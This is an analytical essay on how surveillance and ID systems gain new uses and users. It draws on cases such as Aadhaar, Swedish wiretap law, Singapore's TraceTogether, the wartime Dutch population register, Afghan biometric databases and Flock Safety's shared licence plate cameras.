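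The early savings figures are hard to interpret. After a three-month grace period in twenty pilot districts, about 30% of people had not claimed their cooking gas subsidy, and oil companies expected to save about 20% of the subsidy bill. Some of the missing claimants were presumably fake, but others may have been real customers who had not managed to link their accounts. An unclaimed subsidy reduced the bill by the same amount in either case.

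In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar report a randomised experiment covering 15 million recipients of subsidised grain in the state of Jharkhand. Some areas began to require a biometric check at the ration shop before others did. On its own, the requirement did not reduce the amount of missing grain, and it cut benefits by 10% for people who had not already linked an Aadhaar number. The state later used records of these checks to reduce the grain it sent to the shops. Less grain then went missing, but more genuine recipients lost part of their rations.

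The same economists had earlier tested a different biometric payment card in Andhra Pradesh and found that wages for public works arrived faster and with less theft, without reducing access. One difference is that Andhra Pradesh kept paying people who had no card. Biometric checks can help recipients, but the benefit seems to depend on whether people who fail the check still get paid.

Officials have often promised that people without the ID would still receive services. Inc42's *Aadhaar Not Mandatory To Avail Public Services* reports that UIDAI told governments not to refuse essential services for lack of Aadhaar, days after the central government had assured the Supreme Court that nobody had been refused for that reason. The Jharkhand results make that assurance hard to believe as a general claim.

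### Aadhaar in 2026

The court's 2013 order achieved little in the long run, as the rules for cooking gas show. Since 1 October 2026, households have had to pass a biometric Aadhaar check to get subsidised refills. Burt (2026), in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India's digital ID mandatory*, questions how voluntary the scheme remains. A household can still buy gas at full price, so nobody is legally required to enrol, but the subsidy may be reason enough for a poor family to do so.

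Further requirements followed within weeks. Delhi made proof of Aadhaar a condition of its electricity subsidy, according to Hindustan Times' *Aadhaar proof mandatory for Delhi power subsidy beneficiaries* (2026). The central government did the same for a children's scholarship, though The Indian Awaaz's *Govt makes Aadhaar mandatory for Children Scheme of PM CARES* (2026) reports that officials must accept other documents from a child who has no number or fails the check. Macdonald's *UIDAI plans Aadhaar reforms for Indians abroad as it broadens domestic use* (2026) reports that UIDAI is also expanding biometric checks and electronic customer verification, and plans to extend the system to Indians abroad.

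Some current opponents of Aadhaar think the number is too easy to get. In June 2026 the Supreme Court asked the central and state governments to respond to a petition that would restrict Aadhaar to proving identity. The Pioneer's *SC seeks Centre, States' response on Aadhaar as identity proof* (2026) reports the petitioner's complaint that officials accept the number as proof of age, residence or citizenship for school places, property purchases, ration cards and voter registration, although the Aadhaar Act says it is not evidence of citizenship, and that illegal immigrants benefit. The petitioner and the privacy campaigners have opposite fears, but both object to institutions accepting one number as proof of so many things.

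In November Delhi took a different course and made Aadhaar checks voluntary on its new citizen data platform. Hindustan Times' *Delhi government allows voter ID, driving licence for citizen services* (2026) reports that the city's IT department must tell people about the alternatives. If clerks readily accept the other documents, this resembles the rule that kept enrolment at 14% in the seven-services example. The same residents still need Aadhaar for the electricity subsidy.

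## How new uses are added

Once everyone is on a register, officials find other uses for it. Britain's wartime register began with three declared purposes and came to be used by thirty-nine agencies. A monitoring system can also grow by revealing more about each person or by losing the limits that lawmakers set for it. Sweden's surveillance laws have changed in all three ways, and Swedish governments publish their reasons for each bill, so readers can follow the argument from one step to the next.

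### Sweden's exception for three people

For his doctoral thesis, Markus Naarttijärvi read the documents behind Swedish surveillance bills from 1945 to 2013. In a Verfassungsblog essay, he distinguishes the scope of surveillance, meaning which people and activities officials may watch, from its depth, meaning how detailed a picture they get of each person. He treats safeguards, such as court approval or a required level of suspicion, as a separate matter. This history shows how a narrow power becomes a wide one, but it cannot explain why people ask for monitoring, because Swedes did not volunteer to have their phones tapped.

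In 1973 Parliament let the Security Service tap the phones of certain foreigners to prevent crimes. The government believed these people belonged to terrorist organisations and wanted to deport them, but could not because they would be in danger abroad. There were usually no more than three of them a year, and a court had to approve the taps. Lawmakers admitted the act was a serious departure from normal legal protections and said they could accept it only because it covered so few people.

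That limit held for more than thirty years. After the murder of the prime minister, Olof Palme, in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered extending the act to Swedish citizens and refused, writing that further exceptions were "out of the question". Another inquiry reached the same conclusion in 1989, although it noted that terrorist attacks remained frequent. In 2007, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the bombings in Madrid and London, Parliament allowed preventive surveillance of anyone if there were particular reasons to think they would commit terrorism or certain other crimes against national security. The government argued that this was not a great departure, because the rules for deportees already existed. It was using the 1973 exception, which lawmakers had accepted because it was so small, as the precedent for a general rule.

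In 2012 Swedish law enforcement agencies gained access to stored metadata (records of who contacted whom and when), including the past locations of phones. Even without a specific suspect, they were allowed to obtain records that could be of "particular importance" in preventing or detecting crimes punishable by two years in prison or more, and they approved their own requests. Sweden moved approval to prosecutors in 2019, after the EU's Court of Justice required a decision by a court or an independent authority. Prosecutors may not be independent enough to satisfy the court, but the change made the system stricter.

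Naarttijärvi found that once Sweden had taken the first step, governments presented each further reform as ordinary by pointing to an earlier one. The 2007 act is his clearest example. In 2012 the government relied more on arguments about efficiency, and warned that excessive regulation could hinder collection. The expansion has continued since. According to the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, law enforcement agencies have been able to intercept calls, bug rooms and search computer systems more widely since 1 October 2023. In a Lund University law thesis, *Hemlig avlyssning utan brottsmisstanke*, Nilsson (2024) notes that preventive wiretapping now extends to murder, weapons and drug crimes, and links the change to a rise in deadly violence among criminals.

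That rise suggests another explanation, that lawmakers were responding to new dangers and would have acted without a precedent. The 1973 act was already in force when the inquiries of 1988 and 1989 refused to extend it, so the precedent was not enough on its own. It took a shock to create demand for a wider law, and the old exception then made that law easier to defend.

Surveillance can deepen without any new law as technology changes what it can collect. In the 1960s, metadata surveillance meant a list of the numbers someone called from a landline, but today it can mean the location of their phone from minute to minute. Swedish legislators nevertheless kept describing metadata as much less sensitive than the content of calls, in almost the same words each time, until European court rulings forced them to change their approach.

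Sweden's signals intelligence is the clearest example of safeguard rollback. In 2008 Parliament let the FRA, the defence agency responsible for it, collect communications from fibre-optic cables that cross the border. After fierce opposition, the government promised to keep this separate from policing, and the police could not tell the FRA what to look for. In 2013 the Security Service and part of the national police gained the power to do this, but could not receive reports on matters already under criminal investigation. The government later decided that this limit was impractical, because the FRA would have to stop reporting on a suspected plot once it became serious enough for the police to open an investigation. In 2019 Sweden removed the limit and instead barred the police from using the reports within criminal investigations.

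The government's reason was sensible, since it would be absurd to lose a warning because the danger had grown. But a similar argument works against almost any safeguard, because a limit has to get in someone's way to protect people. In 2015 lawmakers had also lowered the standard of evidence in the 2007 act, after an evaluation found that the Security Service had trouble meeting it. Naarttijärvi thinks rollbacks of safeguards receive less political attention than new powers because they are made through intricate legal changes.

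### Why a second use is cheap

Some new uses would never have justified a system of their own. Suppose a city buys number-plate cameras for 100 because they will prevent car thefts worth 120. The tax office would also like to know which people who claim to live abroad drive around the city every week. That information is worth 40, too little to justify buying the cameras. But once the cameras exist, sending the tax office a copy of the log costs only 10, so the new use has a net benefit of 30.

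The city has now done something it would have rejected at the start, although nobody has changed their mind about privacy, crime or tax. Suppose the tax checks also harm drivers by 60, through lost privacy and mistaken investigations, and the tax office ignores this. The cameras alone left the city 20 better off. With the tax checks, it is 10 worse off than if it had never bought the cameras (20 + 30 − 60). A resident who foresaw this would vote against the cameras, and the city would miss the gain of 20 it could have had by keeping the tax office out.

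The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), calls this a cost-lowering slippery slope and shows how it can work through voting. In his example, 20% of voters want no street cameras. Another 20% want them only if the police soon wipe the tapes and do not use face recognition. The remaining 60% want cameras with face recognition and permanent storage, but will accept simple cameras if they cannot get that. Three in ten of those who want either kind of camera think installation costs too much.

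| What voters want | Share of voters | Vote for simple cameras at full cost | Vote for face recognition once cameras exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cameras | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple cameras only | 20% | 14% | 0% |
| Cameras with face recognition | 60% | 42% | 60% |
| Total in favour | | 56% | 60% |

If someone had proposed cameras with face recognition at the start, only 42% would have voted for them. Simple cameras pass with 56% of the vote, and once the city has paid for them, face recognition passes with 60%. People who want only simple cameras have to choose between no cameras and a high risk of face recognition, and some of them may regret their first vote.

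Existing monitoring infrastructure can lower legal barriers to new uses as well as financial ones. American police cannot legally search every home for guns, but Volokh thinks that after a ban, a gun register might give them lawful grounds to search the homes of registered owners who had not handed in their guns.

Danish police found a similarly easy new use for their DNA database in 2000, the year it opened. *Reassembling surveillance creep* (Bøge and Lauritsen, 2017) describes how Parliament had set it up for serious crimes such as murder, sexual assault and arson, and did not let the police register burglars. Police on the island of Bornholm noticed that burglars often left cigarette butts and drink bottles behind, and a new technique could extract DNA from such small traces. The law also let them store unidentified DNA from any crime scene. When they charged someone with burglary, they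 could compare the suspect's DNA with the stored traces without registering the suspect. An early match led to 44 counts of burglary and theft, and other districts copied the method. By 2004 the database held more unidentified profiles from burglaries than all its other profiles combined, and in 2005 Parliament agreed to let the police register burglars too.

The American Social Security number shows that the spread of new uses depends on whether adopting them is worth the effort. According to *The Story of the Social Security Number* (2009), an official history, the government created it in 1936 solely to track workers' earnings for their benefits. In 1943 a presidential order told federal agencies to use it in any new system of permanent account numbers for individuals. The order had little effect because agencies had no real incentive to change their records, according to the Social Security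 Administration's *Report to Congress on Options for Enhancing the Social Security Card*. Computers made a single number much more useful. The Civil Service Commission adopted it for federal employees in 1961, and the tax authority followed in 1962. In 1970 Congress told banks to collect it from all their customers. A government report in 1973 concluded that a national identifier was undesirable and that this number was unsuitable for the purpose, but Congress later required it from food stamp households and blood donors. By 2008 nearly every legal resident had one. That year another presidential order made its use in new federal systems optional, but by then states and private companies relied on it as well. The main abuse the official history describes is identity theft, so the number is better evidence of how uses multiply than of how a state gains control over people.

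### When the cost argument fails

Volokh's result depends on how opinion divides. If 35% of voters wanted simple cameras only and 45% wanted face recognition, the cameras would pass with 56%, but face recognition would later fail with only 45%. Voters go on to approve the further use only when a majority already favours it in principle and the expense is holding some of them back. A government that can add uses without a vote doesn't need that majority.

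The argument also fails when the new use would have come anyway. If the tax information had been worth 110, the tax office would have bought its own cameras, and the cameras for catching thieves would only have saved it money. It is usually difficult to tell whether a new use would have come anyway. Volokh notes that England, New York City and Australia confiscated some guns after introducing registration, but says it is impossible to be sure that registration helped cause this, so he relies on invented examples.

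New uses can be hard to add even when a system already exists. EU countries agreed to let their police forces search one another's DNA databases, and planned to have the network running by August 2011. Bøge and Lauritsen report that it was only partly working five years later. Some countries had no database, others lacked a political majority for the change, and many had to replace software that was incompatible with the other countries' systems.

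Governments could create this kind of difficulty on purpose. Volokh suggests buying cameras that are incompatible with face recognition, or relying on a constitutional ban. In the city example, raising the cost of the tax link from 10 to 50 would stop it. On his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, he recommends asking what information and tools a measure would give the government, and which later actions they would make cheaper.

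### TraceTogether

Singapore's contact-tracing app is a useful test of the argument because the police could use its data with almost no extra effort. TraceTogether used Bluetooth to record which other users a person had been near, and kept an encrypted record on the phone for 25 days. If the user caught Covid-19, the health ministry collected the record to find the person's contacts. The minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, told Parliament on 5 June 2020 that 1.5 million people had downloaded the app voluntarily, and assured members that "this data is only used for contact tracing" (*TraceTogether Programme*, 2020).

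In November the government linked the next stage of reopening to a sign-up rate of at least 70%, according to *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures)(Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether*, a speech Pritam Singh (2021) gave as leader of the opposition. Sign-ups were around 50% in early December and reached 70% on 21 December, as the government handed out Bluetooth tokens that worked without a smartphone.

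By then Balakrishnan knew his assurance was wrong. Mothership (2021), a Singaporean news site, reports that in late October a member of the public asked him if he was certain the police would not use the data in murder cases. His staff checked and told him that the Criminal Procedure Code applied. Section 20 of the code lets the police order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation, and they had already requested TraceTogether data once. Balakrishnan then discussed with cabinet colleagues whether to exempt the data. The public found out on 4 January 2021, when Desmond Tan, a junior home affairs minister, answered an MP's question by saying that the police could obtain "any data" for criminal investigations (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*).

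The next day Balakrishnan (2021), in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, told Parliament that he "had not thought of" the code when he made his promise. He pointed out that the police could also get bank and phone records. By then 78% of residents had signed up. Nobody had changed the law or redesigned the app, so this was again a case of altered affordances. The police had long had the power to demand data, but before the app there was no record of who had stood near whom.

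The government moved quickly to limit the power. It introduced a bill on 1 February and Parliament passed it the following day. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), from the digital ministry, explains that officials could use the data only for contact tracing and for investigating seven categories of serious offence:

- crimes involving explosives, firearms or other dangerous weapons
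- terrorism
- killing or causing life-threatening injury
- drug crimes that carry the death penalty
- escape from custody by someone likely to cause imminent harm
- kidnapping
- serious sexual assault

An official who misused the data faced a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, up to two years in prison, or both. Agencies also had to delete the data as soon as practicable after the pandemic. More than 80% of the population had signed up by then.

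### A broken promise or a quick repair

Critics could point out that the government had legalised police use instead of keeping its word. *'Trust was broken', PSP opposes TraceTogether Bill* (Fan, 2021) reported that the Progress Singapore Party voted against the bill and urged the government to "keep to its original promise". A stricter model was available in Australia, which had barred its police from using contact-tracing data in other investigations. In *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, the opposition MP Sylvia Lim (2021) asked why nobody in government had corrected the ministers' assurances for months. Between the minister's discovery and the public disclosure, sign-ups rose from at most about half the population to more than 70%, and those who joined did so on terms he knew were false. The original wording is now harder to check, because MDDI's *Factsheet* (2020) carries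 a note that the ministry updated it on 6 January 2021.

Singh's Workers' Party shared some of these complaints but supported the bill because it gave people more privacy than section 20 alone. The bill limited the offences to a list that only Parliament could change. Tan also promised that only officers of inspector rank or above could make a request, and that the Criminal Investigation Department would have to approve it. Lim worried that phrases such as "serious sexual assault such as rape" left the limits of the categories vague. Some MPs wanted wider police access. Tan (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, told those who asked to add molestation and crimes against vulnerable people that these were grave but less serious than the listed offences.

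Balakrishnan defended the exceptions by asking MPs to imagine the parents of a kidnapped child begging the police to unlock the child's token: "Which one of you would refuse?" Probably nobody would, which is why easy reuse is hard to resist. Hardly any use of an existing record looks unreasonable when judged one emergency at a time. The damage to public trust appears only when people consider the exceptions together, and Singh argued that convenience for the police might not justify that damage in a pandemic.

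The police hardly used the power. Tan told Parliament that they had requested the data once, for a murder in May 2020, and had learned nothing useful because the suspect's phone did not have the app. In April 2022 the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam (2022), confirmed in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* that there had been no further use. These accounts come from the government, but ministers gave them in Parliament, and misuse was by then a crime. TraceTogether does not fit the full pattern, because there is no sign that the data gave the state any real control over the people who had joined. Adding a new use had become almost effortless, but the data was of little value to the police, and the 2021 law made new uses harder to add again.

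It is less clear whether the repair restored people's trust. Balakrishnan noted that 350 people had asked the government to delete their data in the month after the disclosure, while 390,000 had joined. But Singh said some users switched on the app to enter a building and then turned Bluetooth off, so signing up did not show that a person was willing to be recorded.

The shutdown took almost two years. The health ministry stopped uploading TraceTogether records on 26 April 2022, according to MOH's *TraceTogether Data* (2023). The following February, the government declared the system dormant but kept users' registration details so that it could be restarted quickly if a dangerous variant emerged, according to Ong's *Opening Remarks by Minister for Health Mr Ong Ye Kung* (2023). MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) reports that officials later dismantled the system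 and, by 1 February 2024, had deleted those details and all the contact data except the records from the murder case. The police will keep those records indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction.

In March 2024 the government proposed repealing the 2021 limits because the system they governed no longer existed. In *Speech by Mr Ong Ye Kung, Minister for Health*, Ong (2024) said that technology would have changed by the next pandemic and that the government would return to Parliament with a new law "if necessary". Section 20 is a general power, so unless Parliament acts again, it would cover the next tracing system as it covered TraceTogether in 2020.

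## How records reach agencies and rulers nobody had in mind

Singapore's police could obtain TraceTogether records under the same government that built the app. In other cases, control of the system passes to new people. An invader can capture a population register, or a town can connect its cameras to a network that officers in hundreds of other places can search. The forms and cameras may stay the same, so the people in the records may not notice the change.

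### The Dutch population register

During the 1930s the Netherlands built a register meant to hold a current record of every resident. In 1938 H. W. Methorst, director-general of the Central Bureau of Statistics, reported that it would follow each person "from cradle to grave", simplify the work of town halls and help social research. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) describes its use after Germany invaded in May 1940. By early 1941 J. L. Lentz, Methorst's successor as head of population registration, had adapted the system to create special registers of Jews and Roma. These registers and the accompanying identity cards helped the occupiers find and arrest people, whom they then deported to the death camps.

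A Dutch official who already ran the system converted it for the Nazi occupiers. Seltzer and Anderson list six Holocaust cases and blame the misuse of data on Nazi initiative alone in only two, Germany and Poland. In France and Norway, the heads of the statistical agencies themselves proposed large new data collections.

The Dutch case suggests that a new ruler can collect information missing from a population register within months. In January 1941 a German decree ordered Jews in the Netherlands to register themselves, and officials could check their answers against a register that already had everyone's address. Around 1950 a British official still took some comfort that his country's register could not identify Jews.

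About 73% of Dutch Jews died, the highest rate in occupied western Europe, compared with 40% of Jews in Belgium and 25% in France. If the register explained the whole difference from Belgium, it would account for 33 deaths per 100 Jews. It probably explains less, because the three countries differed in other ways. A civilian administration under a committed Nazi governed the Netherlands, while the German army ran Belgium and the occupied part of France. Until November 1942, Jews in France could also flee to a southern zone without German troops. The occupiers had Jews registered in Belgium and France too, but the Dutch records were unusually complete and current.

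A comparison within the Netherlands gives better evidence. Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, though they lived under the same occupiers. Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that many refugees avoided registration. This is persuasive, but people who had already fled the Nazis once may also have been quicker to hide, whether or not they were registered. Some contemporaries thought the register mattered a great deal. In September 1941 the German commissioner for administration and justice stressed its importance, and in March 1943 members of the Dutch resistance attacked Amsterdam's registry office to destroy the records.

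Survival also varied widely from one Dutch town to another. Marnix Croes (2006), in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, links part of this variation to how fiercely the German security police and their Dutch helpers hunted for people in hiding. Robert Braun (2016), in *Religious Minorities and Resistance to Genocide*, found that Jews were more likely to escape deportation if they lived near churches of a local religious minority, such as Catholics in a Protestant area. Members of these minorities were better at organising rescue in secret. Since the whole country had the same register, it cannot explain these local differences by itself. But it could still have raised the death rate everywhere by forcing people to hide to survive and by making false papers harder to use. The evidence supports the claim that the register made the deportations faster and more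 complete, but gives no reliable figure for how many deaths it caused.

The register shows the risk in the enrolment example, in which one country in a hundred ends up with a hostile government that inherits the records. It does not fit the full pattern, because residents could not opt out.

### Afghanistan's biometric records

Over two decades, Afghanistan's government and its foreign allies collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs from soldiers, police officers, prisoners and ordinary citizens. The government lost these records to the Taliban when they took Kabul in August 2021, during the American withdrawal.

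In *This is the real story of the Afghan biometric databases abandoned to the Taliban* (2021), the journalists Eileen Guo and Hikmat Noori describe the Afghan Personnel and Pay System, a payroll system that the United States funded from 2016 to stop commanders from collecting wages for soldiers who did not exist. It held about half a million records on members of the army and police. Each profile had at least 40 fields, including the person's career, male relatives and two tribal elders who had vouched for the recruit. These details were useful for catching invented soldiers, who had no real relatives to list, but they would be just as useful to someone hunting for a real soldier in hiding.

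The Taliban also captured some of the handheld scanners that American troops had used to check people's fingerprints and eyes. News coverage at the time focused on these devices, but Guo and Noori thought the government's databases posed the greater danger. The scanners posed a danger too. In 2022 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' group, reported that it had bought several used American military scanners online. One still held the names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, most of them from Afghanistan and Iraq.

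It is much harder to establish what the Taliban have done with the data. Journalists reported in 2016 and 2017, before the takeover, that Taliban fighters had used biometric scanners to identify and kill members of the security forces travelling on buses. Human Rights Watch said in *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* (2022) that the Taliban controlled several of the systems, and that its research suggested they might already have used the data in some cases. The United Nations mission in Afghanistan later recorded at least 218 killings of former officials and members of the security forces between the takeover and June 2023. But neighbours and informers could have identified many of these people, and in a small town everyone may know who served in the police. The records matter most for identifying people who have moved to a city where nobody knows them.

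The public evidence shows that the Taliban gained the ability to search for their former enemies and that they killed many of them, but not how often that ability led to a killing. Afghans had to act without knowing this either. A former soldier who fears that his fingerprints will identify him may avoid government offices, checkpoints and jobs, even if nobody ever runs a search.

### Flock Safety's shared cameras

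Records can also reach new agencies without a change of government, if their owner joins a network. The Atlanta company Flock Safety sells automated licence plate readers to police forces, local governments and private customers such as homeowners' associations. A camera photographs each passing car, and software reads the plate and stores it with the time and place. Police can search for a plate or receive an alert when a wanted car goes by.

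Customers usually buy Flock's cameras to deal with local crime. In November 2023, the City of San Diego's *Crime-Solving Cameras First to Receive Authorization Under Surveillance Ordinance* (2023) quoted the mayor, Todd Gloria, saying that cameras would make communities safer and had helped catch suspects in deadly crimes. But much of the product's value comes from other customers' cameras. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports that more than 5,000 communities use the company's products and that agencies can search the data of other participating communities. An officer enters a plate and a reason, and one search can cover cameras in hundreds of places.

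Suppose 500 towns each have cameras and 50 officers who can search them. One officer in 5,000 misuses the system each year, perhaps to follow a former partner. If every town keeps its records to itself, each town would average one improper search of its cameras every hundred years (50 ÷ 5,000 = 0.01 a year). If all 500 towns share their records, 25,000 officers can search each town's cameras, and each town would average five improper searches a year.

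With or without sharing, officers across the 500 towns make a total of five improper searches a year, but sharing extends each search from 20 cameras to 10,000. The town can still discipline only its own 50 officers. The benefit grows in the same way, because police can follow a stolen car through towns they would otherwise have had to phone. A town that joins gets this benefit at once, but much of the risk falls on drivers from other towns, who cannot vote in that town.

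Sharing also weakens local law. A city can forbid its police to help with immigration enforcement, but it cannot give orders to police in another state. A federal agent without access can also ask a friendly local officer to run the search. Hutto, Texas, cited this gap when it stopped using the cameras, according to a database of cancelled contracts kept by the Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing two cities over plate readers. Officials were concerned that partner agencies did not have to follow the Hutto police's data policies.

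### Immigration and protest searches

Flock's software logs every search, the agency that made it and the reason the officer gave. These logs are the main evidence of how the network has spread access. In a March paper on surveillance technology, the City of Berkeley (2026) reports that outside agencies had searched the city's data with the terms "ICE" and "CBP", the initials of the federal immigration enforcement and border protection agencies. The paper also cites about 600,000 unauthorised searches of data from the Californian city of Mountain View, and an August 2025 Illinois audit that found Flock had broken state law by letting CBP access Illinois records through its national search feature.

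Local officials often did not know how widely they were sharing records. NPR (2026) reports that many found out only afterwards, and that the Border Patrol was among the agencies that had searched their data. In Santa Cruz, California, police shared records with the national network without city officials' knowledge, and Common Dreams (2026) notes that state law bans such sharing. Residents have sometimes learned more than their representatives. *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* (Petrovich, 2026) describes a public records request by Sam Aly, a resident of the Texas city, which showed that hundreds of outside agencies had been searching the city's data for months. The city manager ordered staff to cover the camera lenses before the council voted.

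Police have also used the network around protests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, analysed logs of more than 12 million searches from December 2024 to October 2025 and found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. Some of these may have concerned an assault or a broken window, but no one can tell from a brief entry such as "protest". An officer can also hide the purpose of a search by entering a false reason.

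A count of searches also does not show what happened to the people whose cars officers looked up. A search that listed "ICE" as the reason may have found nothing, or concerned a kidnapping. There is therefore much stronger evidence of wide access than of harm to particular people, though the consequences of some searches and alerts are known. In Los Angeles, a city inspector general alleged that police had investigated 161 car owners in two months because Flock wrongly flagged their cars as stolen, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026). A police officer in Lufkin, Texas, faces 100 felony charges over misuse of Flock information.

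Of the systems described so far, Flock comes closest to the full pattern in a present-day democracy. Towns and residents' associations chose to buy the cameras for protection. Federal agencies have since searched the records for purposes that many of those customers opposed. Building the same network openly would have taken the agencies years and a great deal of money. It is still uncertain how much control over people these searches have produced.

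### What the company and the police say

Flock told NPR that each customer has "sole authority over if, when, and with whom information is shared". *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Flock turned off national search for Californian agencies and blocked searches related to immigration. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, said it had paused "limited pilots" with federal immigration and homeland security agencies, according to SlashGear's *Cities Are Fighting Back Against The Law-Breaking Flock License Plate Cameras*.

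The logs count in the company's favour. A resident of Pflugerville could get a list of who had looked them up by filing a records request, which Lentz's office never gave Dutch Jews. But a log helps only after someone reads it, and customers have sometimes had less control than Flock describes. According to Berkeley's paper, Flock reactivated a camera in Eugene, Oregon, after the police there had ordered it shut down. The department learned of this from a member of the public.

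Supporters' strongest argument is that the cameras solve crimes. Flock says they solve 2,200 a day, according to Landes in *Flock Safety Cameras Made a Georgia Suburb a Surveillance Nightmare*. That would be about 800,000 a year, and even a tenth of that would matter to many victims. But this is the company's own figure, and it does not show how many of the cases police would have solved without the cameras. A better test would compare similar towns with and without cameras, and also compare towns that share their data with towns that do not, since sharing creates much of the risk.

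Some residents want the cameras whatever the studies find. When San Jose, California, considered limits on its system, one woman told the council, "I want the criminals found", and said the cameras helped an understaffed police department. ABC7 News' *San Jose City Council approves plan to restrict Flock camera data, usage* reports that the city kept the cameras and restricted their data and use. Lee's *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (2026) reports that Dunwoody, Georgia, has also kept its cameras.

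Langley advises people who dislike the technology to talk to their city council, according to OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026). That works only if the council has the power to decide. In New Bedford, Massachusetts, the council voted unanimously to ask that the city's 20 cameras be taken down or covered, but GBH (2026) reports that authority over them belonged to the police chief, whom the mayor appoints. The chief had already suspended their use after an officer was accused of using them to track her former partner. Some councils also approve cameras with little discussion. In an article on cancelled contracts, EFF (2025) describes vendors placing deals on consent agendas, the lists of routine items that a council passes together.

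### San Diego changes its mind

About a decade ago, San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on cameras and sensors in streetlights. They were meant for a smart-city platform that would inform residents about matters such as traffic, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), which reposts a San Diego Union-Tribune article. Public opposition ended that scheme. In 2023 the city approved 500 new streetlight cameras with Flock's plate readers, this time openly as a police tool. San Diego had more public scrutiny than most cities, but its council still took three years to reject the cameras.

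By then San Diego had an ordinance that requires the council to review surveillance technologies every year. Hundreds of people spoke at the December 2025 review. The council approved 52 of the police department's 54 policies unanimously, streetlight cameras by 6 to 2 and plate readers by 5 to 3, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025). The following April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the police had signed another deal with Flock. A leader of the coalition opposing the cameras complained that the city had used a "technical loophole" to avoid public review.

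Support fell in October 2026, when councillor Stephen Whitburn, who had repeatedly voted for the cameras, turned against them. He said many residents feared that federal immigration officers were using the data. In November, news broke that the police department had used the cameras in an internal investigation to track one of its own officers and a domestic violence victim with whom he allegedly had a relationship.

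The department said the search was legitimate. According to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026), the department's internal affairs unit had used plate readers in six misconduct investigations, and police said the rules allowed this. It's reasonable to investigate an officer who may be abusing his position, but the city had presented the cameras as a way to catch people who commit deadly crimes. This search also recorded the movements of a possible victim.

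On 16 November the council voted 7–0 to end the use of plate readers and 5–2 to withdraw permission for the streetlight cameras. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a repost of a KPBS report, notes that a majority had voted five months earlier to continue the contract. Gloria, who had said in October that limits on the cameras would amount to "making life easier for criminals", promised not to veto the decision and to switch the cameras off within 24 hours. He said San Diego had some of the strongest protections in the country, but "safeguards alone are not enough". The council renewed its approval for dozens of other police surveillance tools at the same meeting.

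### How many places have cancelled

The number of cancellations depends on who is counting and what they include.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Flock Cameras (Common Dreams) | Flock contracts that customers ended | August 2021 to May 2026 | 82 |
| Secure Justice (TechSpot) | Cities and counties that dropped Flock | 2021 to August 2026 | 214 |
| Institute for Justice | Local governments that cancelled or did not renew with any plate-reader company | January 2025 to 22 October 2026 | 284 |

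Secure Justice, a campaign group in California, recorded 90 of the 214 cancellations in its *Flock Termination Tracker* in August 2026. The tracker includes suspensions as well as contracts that ended. The Institute for Justice leaves out places that only paused their cameras or switched to another supplier, so its total is a more cautious measure of how many places have given up plate readers. That total is also higher and more recent. Both groups oppose the way police now use the cameras, but they list individual places that anyone can check.

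Flock says it is still growing, with new city partnerships outnumbering nonrenewals by about ten to one in 2026. The company has not said how many new customers it has gained, and "nonrenewals" may not include customers who leave mid-contract. In the Institute for Justice's most recent entries, early terminations are the most common kind of cancellation.

Some cancellations were about money. Itasca County, Minnesota, called its cameras "easy money to cut", and Hewitt, Texas, had lost state funding. State governments, including Republican ones, have also added pressure. In late August 2026, Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, stopped state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras, and Florida's transport department barred all plate readers from state highways. The Los Angeles police declined to renew because the contract gave Flock ownership of the data, though The Record reported in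 September that the two sides were still negotiating. Other cities have moved to rival companies, which privacy experts say are no better, according to *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (Diaz, 2026).

The network made the cameras attractive, but each departure leaves the remaining members with fewer cameras to search, which may lead more of them to leave. The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, said the city would not renew because the tool was "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it.

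For now, a city can protect its residents only on its own streets. The city of Newburgh, New York, cancelled its camera contract, but the neighbouring town of Newburgh still uses the cameras. A city resident who drives into the town is recorded without her agreement, under a council she cannot vote for. She can still complain to both councils and ask to see the logs. Dutch Jews in 1941 and Afghan soldiers in 2021 could not do this, because the governments that had collected their details no longer controlled the records.

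## How identity checks become a power to exclude

The plate readers in the town of Newburgh record every passing driver but don't stop anyone. If the town put a barrier beside each camera and raised it only for plates on an approved list, it could decide who drives through. A check becomes a veto when people must go through it before they get what they want, the operator controls who passes, and there is no practical way around it. The veto isn't limited to the check's original purpose, so a barrier meant to keep out stolen cars would also keep out the mayor's critics if someone removed their plates from the list.

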